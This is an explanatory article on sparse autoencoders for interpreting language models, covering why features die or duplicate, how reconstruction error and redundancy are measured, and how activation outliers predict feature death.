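# Reducing dead and redundant features in sparse autoencoders

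## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why do dead and duplicate features matter?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to try to break that activity into parts a person can understand. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces an activation vector, which is a list of numbers, for every token (a word or a piece of one). In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that much of this research uses, each vector has 768 numbers. The SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set called the dictionary. Each direction belongs to one feature, and ideally each feature stands for one concept that the model represents, such as French text or computer code.

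A large part of an SAE's dictionary is often wasted because some features never fire on any input and others are near copies of one another. Both problems leave the SAE with fewer distinct concepts than its size suggests, but they have different causes, and fixing one may not fix the other.

### Superposition

Many of a model's neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

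The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with d. They trained toy networks to store five concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

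Rarity matters because overlapping directions interfere, so superposition works to the extent that concepts rarely occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three concepts whose directions lie in a plane, 120° apart. If only the first is present, with strength t, then measuring the activation along the three directions gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. Setting the negative values to zero removes the interference and recovers the concept's strength exactly. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this case from one where none are present.

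This is why an SAE has more directions than the activation has dimensions. A method limited to d directions, like principal component analysis, has too few to give each concept its own. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. Nobody knows the true number of concepts in advance, so whoever trains the SAE has to guess the width.

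### Encoding and decoding

In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, with σ for the activation function, an SAE consists of two equations:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here x is the activation vector, of length d, and n is the width of the dictionary. The encoder matrix W_enc has n rows of length d, and row i is the pattern that feature i detects. The vector b_pre, of length d, is a fixed offset that the SAE subtracts before encoding and adds back after decoding, while b_enc, of length n, shifts each feature's score up or down. The function σ sets most of the n scores to zero, which gives z, the list of feature activations. The decoder matrix W_dec has n columns of length d, and column i is the direction that feature i adds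 to the output. The result x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, and training reduces the squared difference between the two.

SAEs differ mainly in how they keep z sparse. The ReLU SAE of Bricken and colleagues sets negative scores to zero and adds an L1 penalty to the loss. The penalty is the sum of all the feature activations times a coefficient λ that the researcher has to tune. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that without some pressure toward sparsity, an SAE could reproduce its inputs without separating anything in them. The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of features that ought to be on. Researchers usually require decoder vectors to have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the activations tiny and the decoder vectors long.

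A TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest scores for each input, setting the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced a variant that keeps the B × k largest scores across a batch of B inputs, so the number of active features can vary between inputs. One of the paper's SAEs used a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch, so that the features active on one input don't depend on the other inputs in the batch.

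In a made-up example, the activations have three dimensions, the dictionary has five features, k = 2 and all offsets are zero. The activation vector is x = (1.3, 2.4, 0.8).

| Feature | Encoder vector | Score | After TopK | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1.25, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 2 | (0, −1.25, 0) | −3.0 | 0 | (0.6, −0.8, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1.25) | 1.0 | 1.0 | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) |
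| 4 | (0, 0, −1.25) | −1.0 | 0 | (−0.6, 0, −0.8) |
| 5 | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.65 | 0 | (1, 0, 0) |

To get each score, we multiply the encoder vector with x entry by entry and add the results. Features 1 and 3 have the two largest scores, so the copy is 3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1 × (−0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.2, 2.4, 0.8). It differs from x by (0.1, 0, 0), a total squared error of 0.01. Two activations and the names of two features now represent the whole vector with only that small error.

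### Dead features

Feature 5 had a positive score but came third, so TopK set it to zero. Suppose the same thing happens on every input. Feature 5 is then a dead feature, and the loss gives it no way back. Write e = x − x̂ for the part of the activation that the SAE missed, w_i for the encoder vector of feature i and d_i for its decoder vector. The gradients of the squared error L = ‖e‖² are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,e, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} -2\,(d_i \cdot e)\,(x - b_{\text{pre}}) & \text{if feature } i \text{ is active} \\ 0 & \text{if not.} \end{cases}$$

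When z_i is zero, both are zero. In the example, the missing part (0.1, 0, 0) lies exactly along feature 5's decoder vector, so a small activation of that feature would have made the copy perfect. Training still does not change feature 5. A feature that is off for one input can still be trained on others that activate it, but one that is off for every input is stuck, as Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) put it in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. The standard revival methods all supply a training signal or new weights from outside the main loss.

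In practice, calling a feature dead requires a cut-off, and researchers don't agree on one. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, suggest that a firing rate below 0.01% might count, though they add that the threshold should vary with the setting. A feature for a rare concept that fires once in 100,000 tokens is dead by the second rule but not by the first, since it fires about a hundred times in 10 million tokens. Death rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use similar cut-offs.

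### Redundant features

A redundant feature fires and receives gradient updates like any other, but its direction or firing pattern nearly matches another feature's, so it uses capacity on a concept the dictionary already covers.

Nothing in the loss of a ReLU SAE favours a single feature over a pair of duplicates. Suppose two features, a and b, share the decoder vector d. Together they add (z_a + z_b)d to the reconstruction, so activations of 3.0 and zero give the same result as 1.5 each. The L1 penalty is also the same, because it sums the activations.

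In a TopK SAE, training does penalize copies that fire together, because they take two of the k places. If feature 1 in the table had a copy and both scored 1.5, they would push out feature 3, and the squared error would rise from 0.01 to 0.89. But two copies avoid this penalty if they divide the inputs between them, with one firing on some occurrences of a concept and the other on the rest.

Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case of redundancy, in which an SAE trained with the ordinary reconstruction loss had 593 features clustered around a single direction along which the activations varied a lot. Changing the activations along that direction, after the first token, barely affected the model's output. Another SAE, also trained to preserve the model's output, had two features for the same direction.

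Two similar features can both be useful, however. A wider dictionary may split a feature for the word "bank" into one for investment banks and one for river banks, an example from Barez and colleagues, and this split is an improvement. Any count of redundant features depends on how similar two features must be to qualify.

### Two ways to lose 22,400 features

A dictionary of 32,000 features can represent at most 9,600 concepts if 70% of its features are dead. Simon and colleagues use nearly this example. With identical SAE settings, they found almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They add that the surviving features have to make up for the dead ones and may each end up covering several concepts, which is the problem the SAE was supposed to solve.

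Suppose instead that all 32,000 features are alive. Of these, 8,000 are unique, and the other 24,000 form 1,600 groups of 15 copies each. The dictionary then has 8,000 + 1,600 = 9,600 distinct features and a surplus of 22,400, as before. But someone who checked only for dead features would find no problem, because the death rate is zero.

Checking only for similar directions can also mislead. A dead feature still has a decoder vector, and *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that this vector affects geometric scores of the dictionary without changing what the SAE computes. If a feature died early, its decoder vector is probably still close to its random starting point, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to each other. A dictionary full of dead features could therefore look diverse. An evaluation should check for dead features as well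 as similar directions, and exclude the dead features from the similarity check.

Deleting a dead feature after training changes nothing on inputs where it was inactive, but deleting one of two duplicate features damages the reconstruction wherever that copy was the one firing.

### What the waste costs

The encoder has to score every feature to find out which are active. For 32,000 features and the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, that takes about 24.6 million multiplications per token. The decoder needs only the columns of the active features, so with k = 32 it takes about 24,600, a thousand times fewer. Gao and colleagues found the same imbalance in their optimised code, where the encoder's forward pass was the only dense operation left. If 70% of features are dead, about 17 million of the encoder's 24.6 million multiplications go to scoring features that never activate.

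The computation per token thus grows in proportion to width, and Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Redundancy* that a researcher who wants to study several layers needs a separate SAE for each. Wider SAEs also need more tokens. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as n^0.6. Doubling the width therefore about triples the computation needed to train to convergence, which makes a wider dictionary an inefficient way to compensate for wasted features. Gao and colleagues cite a dictionary of 34 million features, trained by Anthropic on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only 12 million were alive. In their own 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4, 7% of features were dead, which is low for the field but still more than a million features.

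Dead features also cause problems for researchers who interpret the dictionary. If a researcher searches for a concept and finds no feature, they can't tell from the dictionary alone whether the model doesn't represent the concept or the SAE failed to capture it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-feature dictionary. Dead features may not be the cause, since even a dictionary without any might have been too small. But 22 million of the features were dead, and that unused capacity could have represented the missing boroughs.

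Duplicate features also complicate experiments. Researchers often test whether a feature matters by switching it off and checking whether the corresponding concept disappears from the model's responses. Barez and colleagues note that the concept may persist because redundant features still express it. A researcher who switched off only one copy could therefore wrongly conclude that the concept had no influence on the model.

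## How are reconstruction error and redundancy measured?

Papers that propose a remedy for dead or duplicate features usually report how well the SAE reconstructs its input, how many features are alive, how similar the features are, and how easy they are to interpret. Each of these measures has more than one definition, so two papers can use the same name for different quantities.

### Mean squared error and explained variance

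For T activation vectors x_t of length d, with mean x̄, researchers use at least three versions of the squared error:

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{sum}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2, \qquad \text{MSE}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{sum}}}{d}, \qquad \text{NMSE} = \frac{\sum_t\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t\|x_t-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024) add up the squared errors over the d dimensions, while Xu and colleagues average them. Both train on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where d = 768, so an error of 1,000 by the first definition is 1.3 by the second. Gao and colleagues use normalized mean squared error (NMSE), which divides the error by the error from always predicting the mean activation. Explained variance is 1 − NMSE, so it equals one for a perfect reconstruction and zero for an SAE that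 does no better than predicting the mean.

The first two versions also depend on the scale of the activations. If every activation were ten times larger, the same SAE, suitably rescaled, would have a hundred times the MSE. Activation scale differs between models and layers, and some researchers change it before training. Gao and colleagues, for example, rescale every activation vector to length one.

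Explained variance corrects for the overall scale of the activations, but some activations are still easier to reconstruct than others. Mudide and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 24,576 features and k = 64 at several places in GPT-2. The SAEs explained 99.9% of the variance at layer 2 of the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and adds to) and 97.3% at layer 10. They explained 78.2% of the variance in the output of the feed-forward block at layer 8.

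Even figures for the same model and layer can differ. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, Mudide and colleagues report 96.1% for a TopK SAE with 65,536 features and k = 64. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) report about 78% for their own SAE on that layer, with the same width and an L0 of 70, and only slightly more for a standard BatchTopK SAE. One team's SAEs are unlikely to have been that much better.

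The first token of each passage might account for much of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small, the first token's activation is more than ten times as long as the others and very easy to reconstruct. Suppose a passage has 64 tokens, the first token's activation lies at a squared distance of 100 from the mean, and each of the others lies at a squared distance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs the first activation perfectly and explains 70% of the variance of the rest leaves an error of 0.3 × 63 = 18.9 out of a total of 163. Its explained variance is 88% with the first token included and 70% without it.

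Comparisons of reconstruction error also need to account for width and sparsity. Gao and colleagues argue that comparing MSE across widths is unfair because a wider dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. An infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could have a feature for every possible activation vector. Its error would be zero, but we would learn nothing from it about the model's concepts.

### Loss recovered

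A small squared error doesn't guarantee that the SAE kept what the model uses. To test this, researchers put the reconstruction in place of the original activation, let the model finish its computation and measure how well it predicts the next token. With L for the model's average prediction loss (cross-entropy),

$$\text{Loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

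where L_zero is the loss after setting the activations to zero. Variance and loss can come apart in either direction. In layer 2 of GPT-2, Mudide and colleagues' TopK SAE explained 99.9% of the variance of the feed-forward output but recovered only 88.8% of the loss. For the attention output of the same layer, it explained 91.9% of the variance and recovered 99.7% of the loss.

This measure makes even a poor reconstruction look good because its baseline, setting the residual stream to zero, ruins the model's predictions. The 16-million-feature SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

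Large differences between SAEs can also look small when their loss-recovered scores are high. Korznikov and colleagues measured a loss of 2.45 for Gemma 2 2B without an SAE, 2.56 with a BatchTopK SAE and 2.77 with a ReLU SAE, both at an L0 of 40. The ReLU SAE increased the loss by 0.32, nearly three times the BatchTopK SAE's 0.11. If zeroing the activations gave a loss of 12 (an assumed figure), the BatchTopK SAE would recover 98.9% and the ReLU SAE 96.7%. It is therefore better to report the raw increase in loss as well.

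Korznikov and colleagues also use a score based on the KL divergence between the model's whole next-token probability distribution and the original one. This score has the same baseline and so the same weakness.

### How long a silence counts as death?

Let m_i be the largest activation of feature i over a window of tokens. The dead fraction is the share of features for which m_i is zero, or below some tiny threshold ε:

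$$\text{Dead fraction} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,m_i \le \epsilon\,]$$

Whether a feature counts as dead depends heavily on the length of the window. If a feature fires on each token independently with probability p, the chance that it never fires in a window of W tokens is (1 − p)^W, or about e^(−pW) for small p. The table gives this chance that a working feature counts as dead.

| How often the feature fires | One batch of 8,192 tokens | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens |
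|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 tokens | 44% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Once in 100,000 | 92% | 0.005% | almost 0% |
| Once in 1 million | 99% | 37% | 0.005% |
| Once in 10 million | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

Mentions of a rare concept tend to cluster in a few documents, so in real text long silences are more common than this.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures dead features over a window of 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens. It also logs the share of features that are silent within a single batch, but calls this figure noisy because it often marks rare features as dead.

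A window defined in steps is hard to compare with one defined in tokens because batch sizes vary. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) counts a feature as dead after 1,000 steps without firing. Those steps would cover about 2 million tokens with the 2,048-token batches that Korznikov and colleagues use, and 131 million with the 131,072-token batches that Gao and colleagues use. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens would have about an 80% chance of counting as dead with the smaller batches and almost no chance with the larger ones.

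The dead-feature count can also be low for reasons unrelated to the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), no feature counts as dead until training has covered 10 million activations, so the count starts at zero even if many features never fire. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) instead measures the share of features that fire on at least one token of the evaluation set. Adding text to that set can raise this share but never lower it.

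### Nearest-neighbour similarity

Most measures of redundancy start from the decoder vectors. For each feature i, we find the other feature whose decoder vector points most nearly the same way, and record the cosine similarity:

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\ \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Two common summaries are the fraction of features with s_i above a threshold, usually 0.9, and the mean of s_i over the whole dictionary. Here is a made-up dictionary of five unit vectors.

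| Feature | Decoder vector | Nearest neighbour | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | B | 0.96 |
| B | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | A | 0.96 |
| C | (0, 1, 0) | D | 0.60 |
| D | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | E | 0.80 |
| E | (0, 0, 1) | D | 0.80 |

Two of the five features exceed 0.9, so the fraction is 40%. The mean is (0.96 + 0.96 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.80) / 5 = 0.824.

The fraction changes a lot with the threshold. It would be 80% at 0.7, the main setting in Zhang and Wang's *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), and zero at 0.97. The mean needs no threshold, but it can't distinguish a few exact copies from directions that are generally crowded together. If 10% of features have a similarity of 1.0 and the rest have 0.2, the mean is 0.28, the same as if every feature had 0.28. Mudide and colleagues report both the fraction and the mean for this reason.

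The mean also has a floor above zero. Among 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, a direction's nearest neighbour typically has a similarity of roughly 0.15 because there are so many candidates. The floor rises with the number of features and falls with the number of dimensions, so means from different models need different reference points.

Averaging similarity over all pairs of features, instead of only the closest, would hide duplicates almost completely. If a dictionary of 24,576 features consisted entirely of duplicate pairs, only 12,288 of its 302 million pairs would match, which would raise the average by about 0.00004. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses such an average to look for the right L0, which makes sense because a wrong L0 mixes concepts across many features at once.

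Zhang and Wang compare decoder vectors rather than encoder vectors because, they argue, training already discourages copies in the encoder. Two features with the same encoder vector fire on the same inputs with the same strength, so one feature that writes the sum of their decoder vectors could replace both. Training doesn't discourage copies in the decoder in this way if the copies fire on different inputs. Zhang and Wang also found that features with similar decoder vectors tended to have similar written descriptions, though the two were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.42.

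Dead features can make a dictionary look either more diverse or more redundant than it is. In some SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found between 10 and 100 features with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. The paper examined these features in one SAE and found that every neighbour was dead across more than 250 million tokens, so these live features had no live duplicates. Zhang and Wang avoid this problem by removing features that never fire, then counting similar pairs.

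### Flagged features are not all waste

The fraction above the threshold counts every member of a duplicate group, including the one worth keeping. In the five-vector dictionary it was 40%, but merging A and B would free only one feature in five, or 20%. Similarly, if 10% of the features in a large dictionary exceed the threshold and all of them come in pairs, merging each pair frees 5% of the dictionary. In general, if a share F of the features belongs to groups of g copies, the waste is

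$$F\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)$$

The true surplus is half of the flagged share, F, when the copies come in pairs, and it approaches F for large groups. In the earlier example of 32,000 features with 1,600 groups of 15 copies, the flagged share would be 75% and the true surplus 70%.

Mudide and colleagues found that 5 to 10% of features in SAEs made of several experts had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with their nearest neighbor, and they inferred that duplicates reduce capacity by up to 10%. If most of the duplicates are pairs, the loss is closer to 2.5 to 5%, because only one feature in each pair is redundant. They did not report the group sizes needed to determine the actual loss.

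Groups of similar features aren't always well defined, though. Feature A can resemble B, and B can resemble C, while A and C are much less alike. If A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, they are about 26° apart. If C is another 26° from B in the same direction, A and C are 52° apart and their similarity is only 0.62. Whether the three features count as one concept or two depends on how the researcher merges them.

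Some flagged features may also be impossible to merge without losing information. Zhang and Wang describe "feature sharding", in which several features write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE with about 65,000 features trained on the small model Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The similarity between their decoder vectors was 0.74, but between their encoder vectors it was only 0.21. In the test sample, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Adding either feature's decoder direction to the model's activations made the model more likely to produce the same target word, by nearly the same amount. The two features have redundant outputs, but a merged feature would no longer show which kind of word had appeared.

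This pair would not look redundant under a measure based on firing. The Jaccard index divides the number of inputs on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does, which here gives 7 / 366 = 0.019. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) uses this index and treats pairs with values above 0.5 as potentially redundant. But a low Jaccard index doesn't rule out duplicates, since copies that divide the inputs between them rarely fire together. In Zhang and Wang's wider analysis, 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder vectors fired at largely separate positions.

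### Activation overlap between tokens

Xu and colleagues measure redundancy in another way, by asking how many active features two tokens have in common. Let S_i be the set of features active on token i, and let each of T tokens activate k features. Then

$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{k}$$

The score is one if every token activates the same features and zero if no two tokens share any. Xu and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign of redundancy because different tokens then activate mostly the same features.

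The measure can wrongly rank a dictionary with duplicate features above one without them. Suppose the tokens "walked" and "jumped" both involve two concepts, past tense and movement, and k = 2. An ordinary SAE without duplicates has one feature for each concept, so both tokens activate the same two features and the overlap is one, the worst possible score. Now suppose the SAE consists of two experts, each with its own copy of both features, and its router (the component that assigns inputs to experts) sends "walked" to the first expert and "jumped" to the second. The tokens share no features, so the overlap is zero, the best possible score, even though every feature has a duplicate.

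Xu and colleagues recognise this problem, writing that the low overlap of their single-expert models is misleading because similar tokens activate different sets of redundant features. But they still use the measure for models with several active experts, where they read a fall in overlap as an improvement. In the single-expert models, their method raised the overlap, and they read that as an improvement too. The measure is weak evidence of improvement if a change in either direction can count as one.

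The choice of tokens adds to the difficulty. Xu and colleagues used 13,500 verbs, and we would expect verbs to share some features even in a good dictionary. The overlap also depends on the SAE's width. If an SAE picked 32 of 768 features at random for each token, two tokens would share 4.2% of their active features on average. With 24,576 features, they would share 0.13%.

### Automated interpretability

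Automated interpretability replaces the human reader with language models. One model receives passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, or a fresh session of the same one, uses only that description to predict where the feature fires. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) calls one version detection, in which the second model predicts whether a whole passage activates the feature. In a stricter version, called simulation, the second model predicts the feature's activation on every token.

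Korznikov and colleagues use detection. They select 1,000 live features at random, have GPT-4o-mini describe each one from up to ten passages, and test the description on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would give 50%.

The balanced test set matters for rare features. Zhang and Wang consider a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and fires on 0.01% of tokens. It may never fire in a small random sample, in which case a judge who always answered "no" would be right every time, however bad the description. But the random passages in a balanced set may be too easy. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" is far too broad, but it scored well because it covers every case where the feature fires.

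High scores can also come from the way the test was built. In fuzzing, a third version, the judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether they fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. Passages where the feature was inactive had 3.6 marks on average, against 1.9 where it was active. A rule that used only the mark count, and was given the number of marks in the inactive passages, reached 96.9% accuracy without using any description, while the language models that had judged the descriptions reached 83.8%. Chen found no sign that those models were using the mark count, and didn't show that published rankings are wrong. The results do show that a high score on such a test is by itself little evidence that the description is good.

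None of these scores can detect dead or duplicate features. The sample excludes dead features, so an SAE with 90% dead features can score as well as one with none. *Shaped SAEs* also leaves out features with fewer than 20 activating passages, which removes many rare ones. The sample includes duplicates, but each can get a high score with the same description.

Small differences may also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the interpretability test from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations, five times on one SAE. The average score was 0.839, and Chanin calculates that the scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin also tracked many SAEBench scores during training, and none separated the SAEs as clearly as MSE did, although MSE is the least informative of these measures about whether the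 features are distinct.

### Equal computation or equal width

A mixture-of-experts SAE divides its dictionary among several small SAEs and uses only some of them for each input. This makes it cheaper to run than an ordinary, or dense, SAE of the same width, so a researcher who compares the two has to decide what to hold equal. Mudide and colleagues define two options. A width-matched comparison gives both SAEs the same total number of features and lets the expert SAE use less computation. A FLOP-matched comparison gives both the same computation per input and lets the expert SAE have more features. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication.)

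With n features in total, N experts of equal size, one active expert per input and B activation vectors in a batch, Mudide and colleagues estimate the cost of a training step as

$$\text{FLOPs}_{\text{dense}} = 6\,(2nd)\,B, \qquad \text{FLOPs}_{\text{expert}} = 6\left(dN + \frac{2nd}{N}\right)B \approx \frac{12\,nd\,B}{N}$$

The term 2nd counts the encoder and decoder weights. The term dN counts the router's weights, which are negligible. The factor of six accounts for the forward pass and the gradients. If the router activates several experts per input, the term 2nd/N grows in proportion to the number of active experts. Two of the designs that Mudide and colleagues tested on GPT-2 small compare with a dense SAE as follows.

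| SAE | Total features | Features scored per input | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 24,576 | 24,576 | 226.5 million |
| 32 experts, width-matched | 24,576 | 768 | 7.2 million |
| 8 experts, FLOP-matched | 196,608 | 24,576 | 226.5 million |

The formulas assume that every weight in use takes part in every operation. The optimised code of Gao and colleagues skips most of the computation for inactive features, which reduces the compute of a dense TopK SAE by a factor of up to six. An expert SAE can use the same shortcuts, but they save less compute if its experts are so small that a large share of their features is active.

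The width-matched comparison is more informative about redundancy, because at a fixed width every duplicate takes the place of a feature that could have been different. A FLOP-matched comparison can hide duplicates. If half of the 196,608 features in the table were surplus copies, the expert SAE would still have four times as many distinct features as the dense one, and could easily have a lower error. The FLOP-matched comparison also compares MSE across different widths, which favours the wider SAE.

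FLOP-matched comparisons can differ in which SAE the researcher resizes. Mudide and colleagues kept the dense SAE at 24,576 features and enlarged the expert SAE, while Xu and colleagues kept the expert SAE at 24,576 features and shrank the dense one to 768. This smaller dense baseline has only as many features as the activations have dimensions, so it has no extra directions for concepts in superposition. At the highest L0 they tested, 128, a sixth of its features are active on every input. An expert SAE with lower error than this baseline makes better use of a very small amount of compute, but it might still do worse than a dense SAE of normal width.

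## Why do some features never fire?

The same SAE settings produce almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3. The share can also vary widely between layers of a single model. On ESM3, another protein model, Simon and colleagues found more than 80% of features dead in early layers and less than 20% in later ones. Because the SAE settings were the same in each comparison, the differences must come from the activations.

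Earlier work attributed dead features to training instead. Templeton, Batson and Henighan (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, studied the very wide ReLU SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, in which most features fired extremely rarely. They concluded that the L1 penalty was killing features before they learned a useful direction. A high L1 coefficient did kill about 80% of the features in one ReLU SAE that Simon and colleagues trained, where every feature was alive at the start. But on models like AlphaFold3, most features are dead before training begins.

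### A constant shift and a varying signal

In layers with many dead features, a few dimensions of the activation have a large value that barely changes from token to token. Suppose one dimension is always close to 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The SAE starts with random encoder vectors of length one and all offsets at zero. If a feature's weight on the large dimension is 0.01, that dimension adds about 10 to the feature's score on every input, and if the weight is −0.01, it subtracts about 10. The other dimensions together add an amount with a standard deviation of only about 1, so the score is practically always positive in the first case and negative in the second.

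With μ for the mean activation, any feature's score splits into two parts:

$$w_i\cdot x = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal varies. Simon and colleagues measure how far the shift dominates with a ratio that they call outlier severity:

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

Here σ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations, not the activation function. If the activations in the example have 768 dimensions, ‖σ‖ is about 28 and γ is about 36.

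A feature is dead by ReLU if its shift is so negative that no signal brings its score above zero. It is dead by TopK if its score is sometimes positive but never among the k largest. As γ grows, death by ReLU approaches 50%, because half of all random directions point away from the mean. In a TopK SAE, the k features that point most nearly along the mean eventually take all k places, so the total death rate approaches 1 − k/n. Those k features fire on every input, so they aren't much use either.

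### Predicting the death rate from γ

Simon and colleagues derive the death rate of an untrained SAE from γ. The dot product of a random unit vector with any fixed vector v is roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d across features. By the same argument, a typical feature's signal has a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d across inputs.

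A feature with a negative shift survives if its signal outweighs the shift on at least one input. Among N inputs, the largest signal is typically about C standard deviations above zero, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26. A feature is then dead by ReLU if its shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts turns this threshold into −C/γ, which gives

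$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

The number of dimensions cancels out, so γ is comparable between models of different sizes.

In a TopK SAE, a positive score isn't enough. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between features that nearly the same k features have the highest scores on every input. To join them, a feature has to reach a score of about t_k standard deviations of the shifts, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). Raising the threshold from zero to t_k gives

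$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. The formulas then give these rates:

| | γ = 5 | γ = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| C/γ | 0.852 | 0.284 |
| Dead by ReLU, Φ(−C/γ) | 19.7% | 38.8% |
| t_k − C/γ | 1.568 | 2.136 |
| Dead by TopK, Φ(t_k − C/γ) | 94.2% | 98.4% |
| Features still alive, out of 8,192 | about 480 | about 130 |

The two rates shouldn't be added, because the TopK formula counts every feature that never reaches the top k, including those dead by ReLU. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and about 98% of its features were dead at the start, as the formula predicts.

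The number of inputs has little effect on the predicted rate of death by ReLU. At γ = 15, the rate falls only from 40.2% with 10,000 inputs to 37.6% with 1 million. The number of inputs does matter a great deal when deciding whether a rare feature is dead.

### The test on 454 layers

Simon and colleagues first checked the formulas on synthetic activations, where they could set γ directly. The ReLU formula matched closely, and the TopK formula became accurate when γ was above about 3. At lower values, the TopK formula's main assumption fails because the signal can still change which features rank highest.

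They then measured γ and the initial death rate for 454 layers from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK, where 1 would mean that both put the layers in exactly the same order. This is strong evidence for a formula with no fitted parameters, though neighbouring layers of a model tend to have similar activations, so there are fewer than 454 independent tests.

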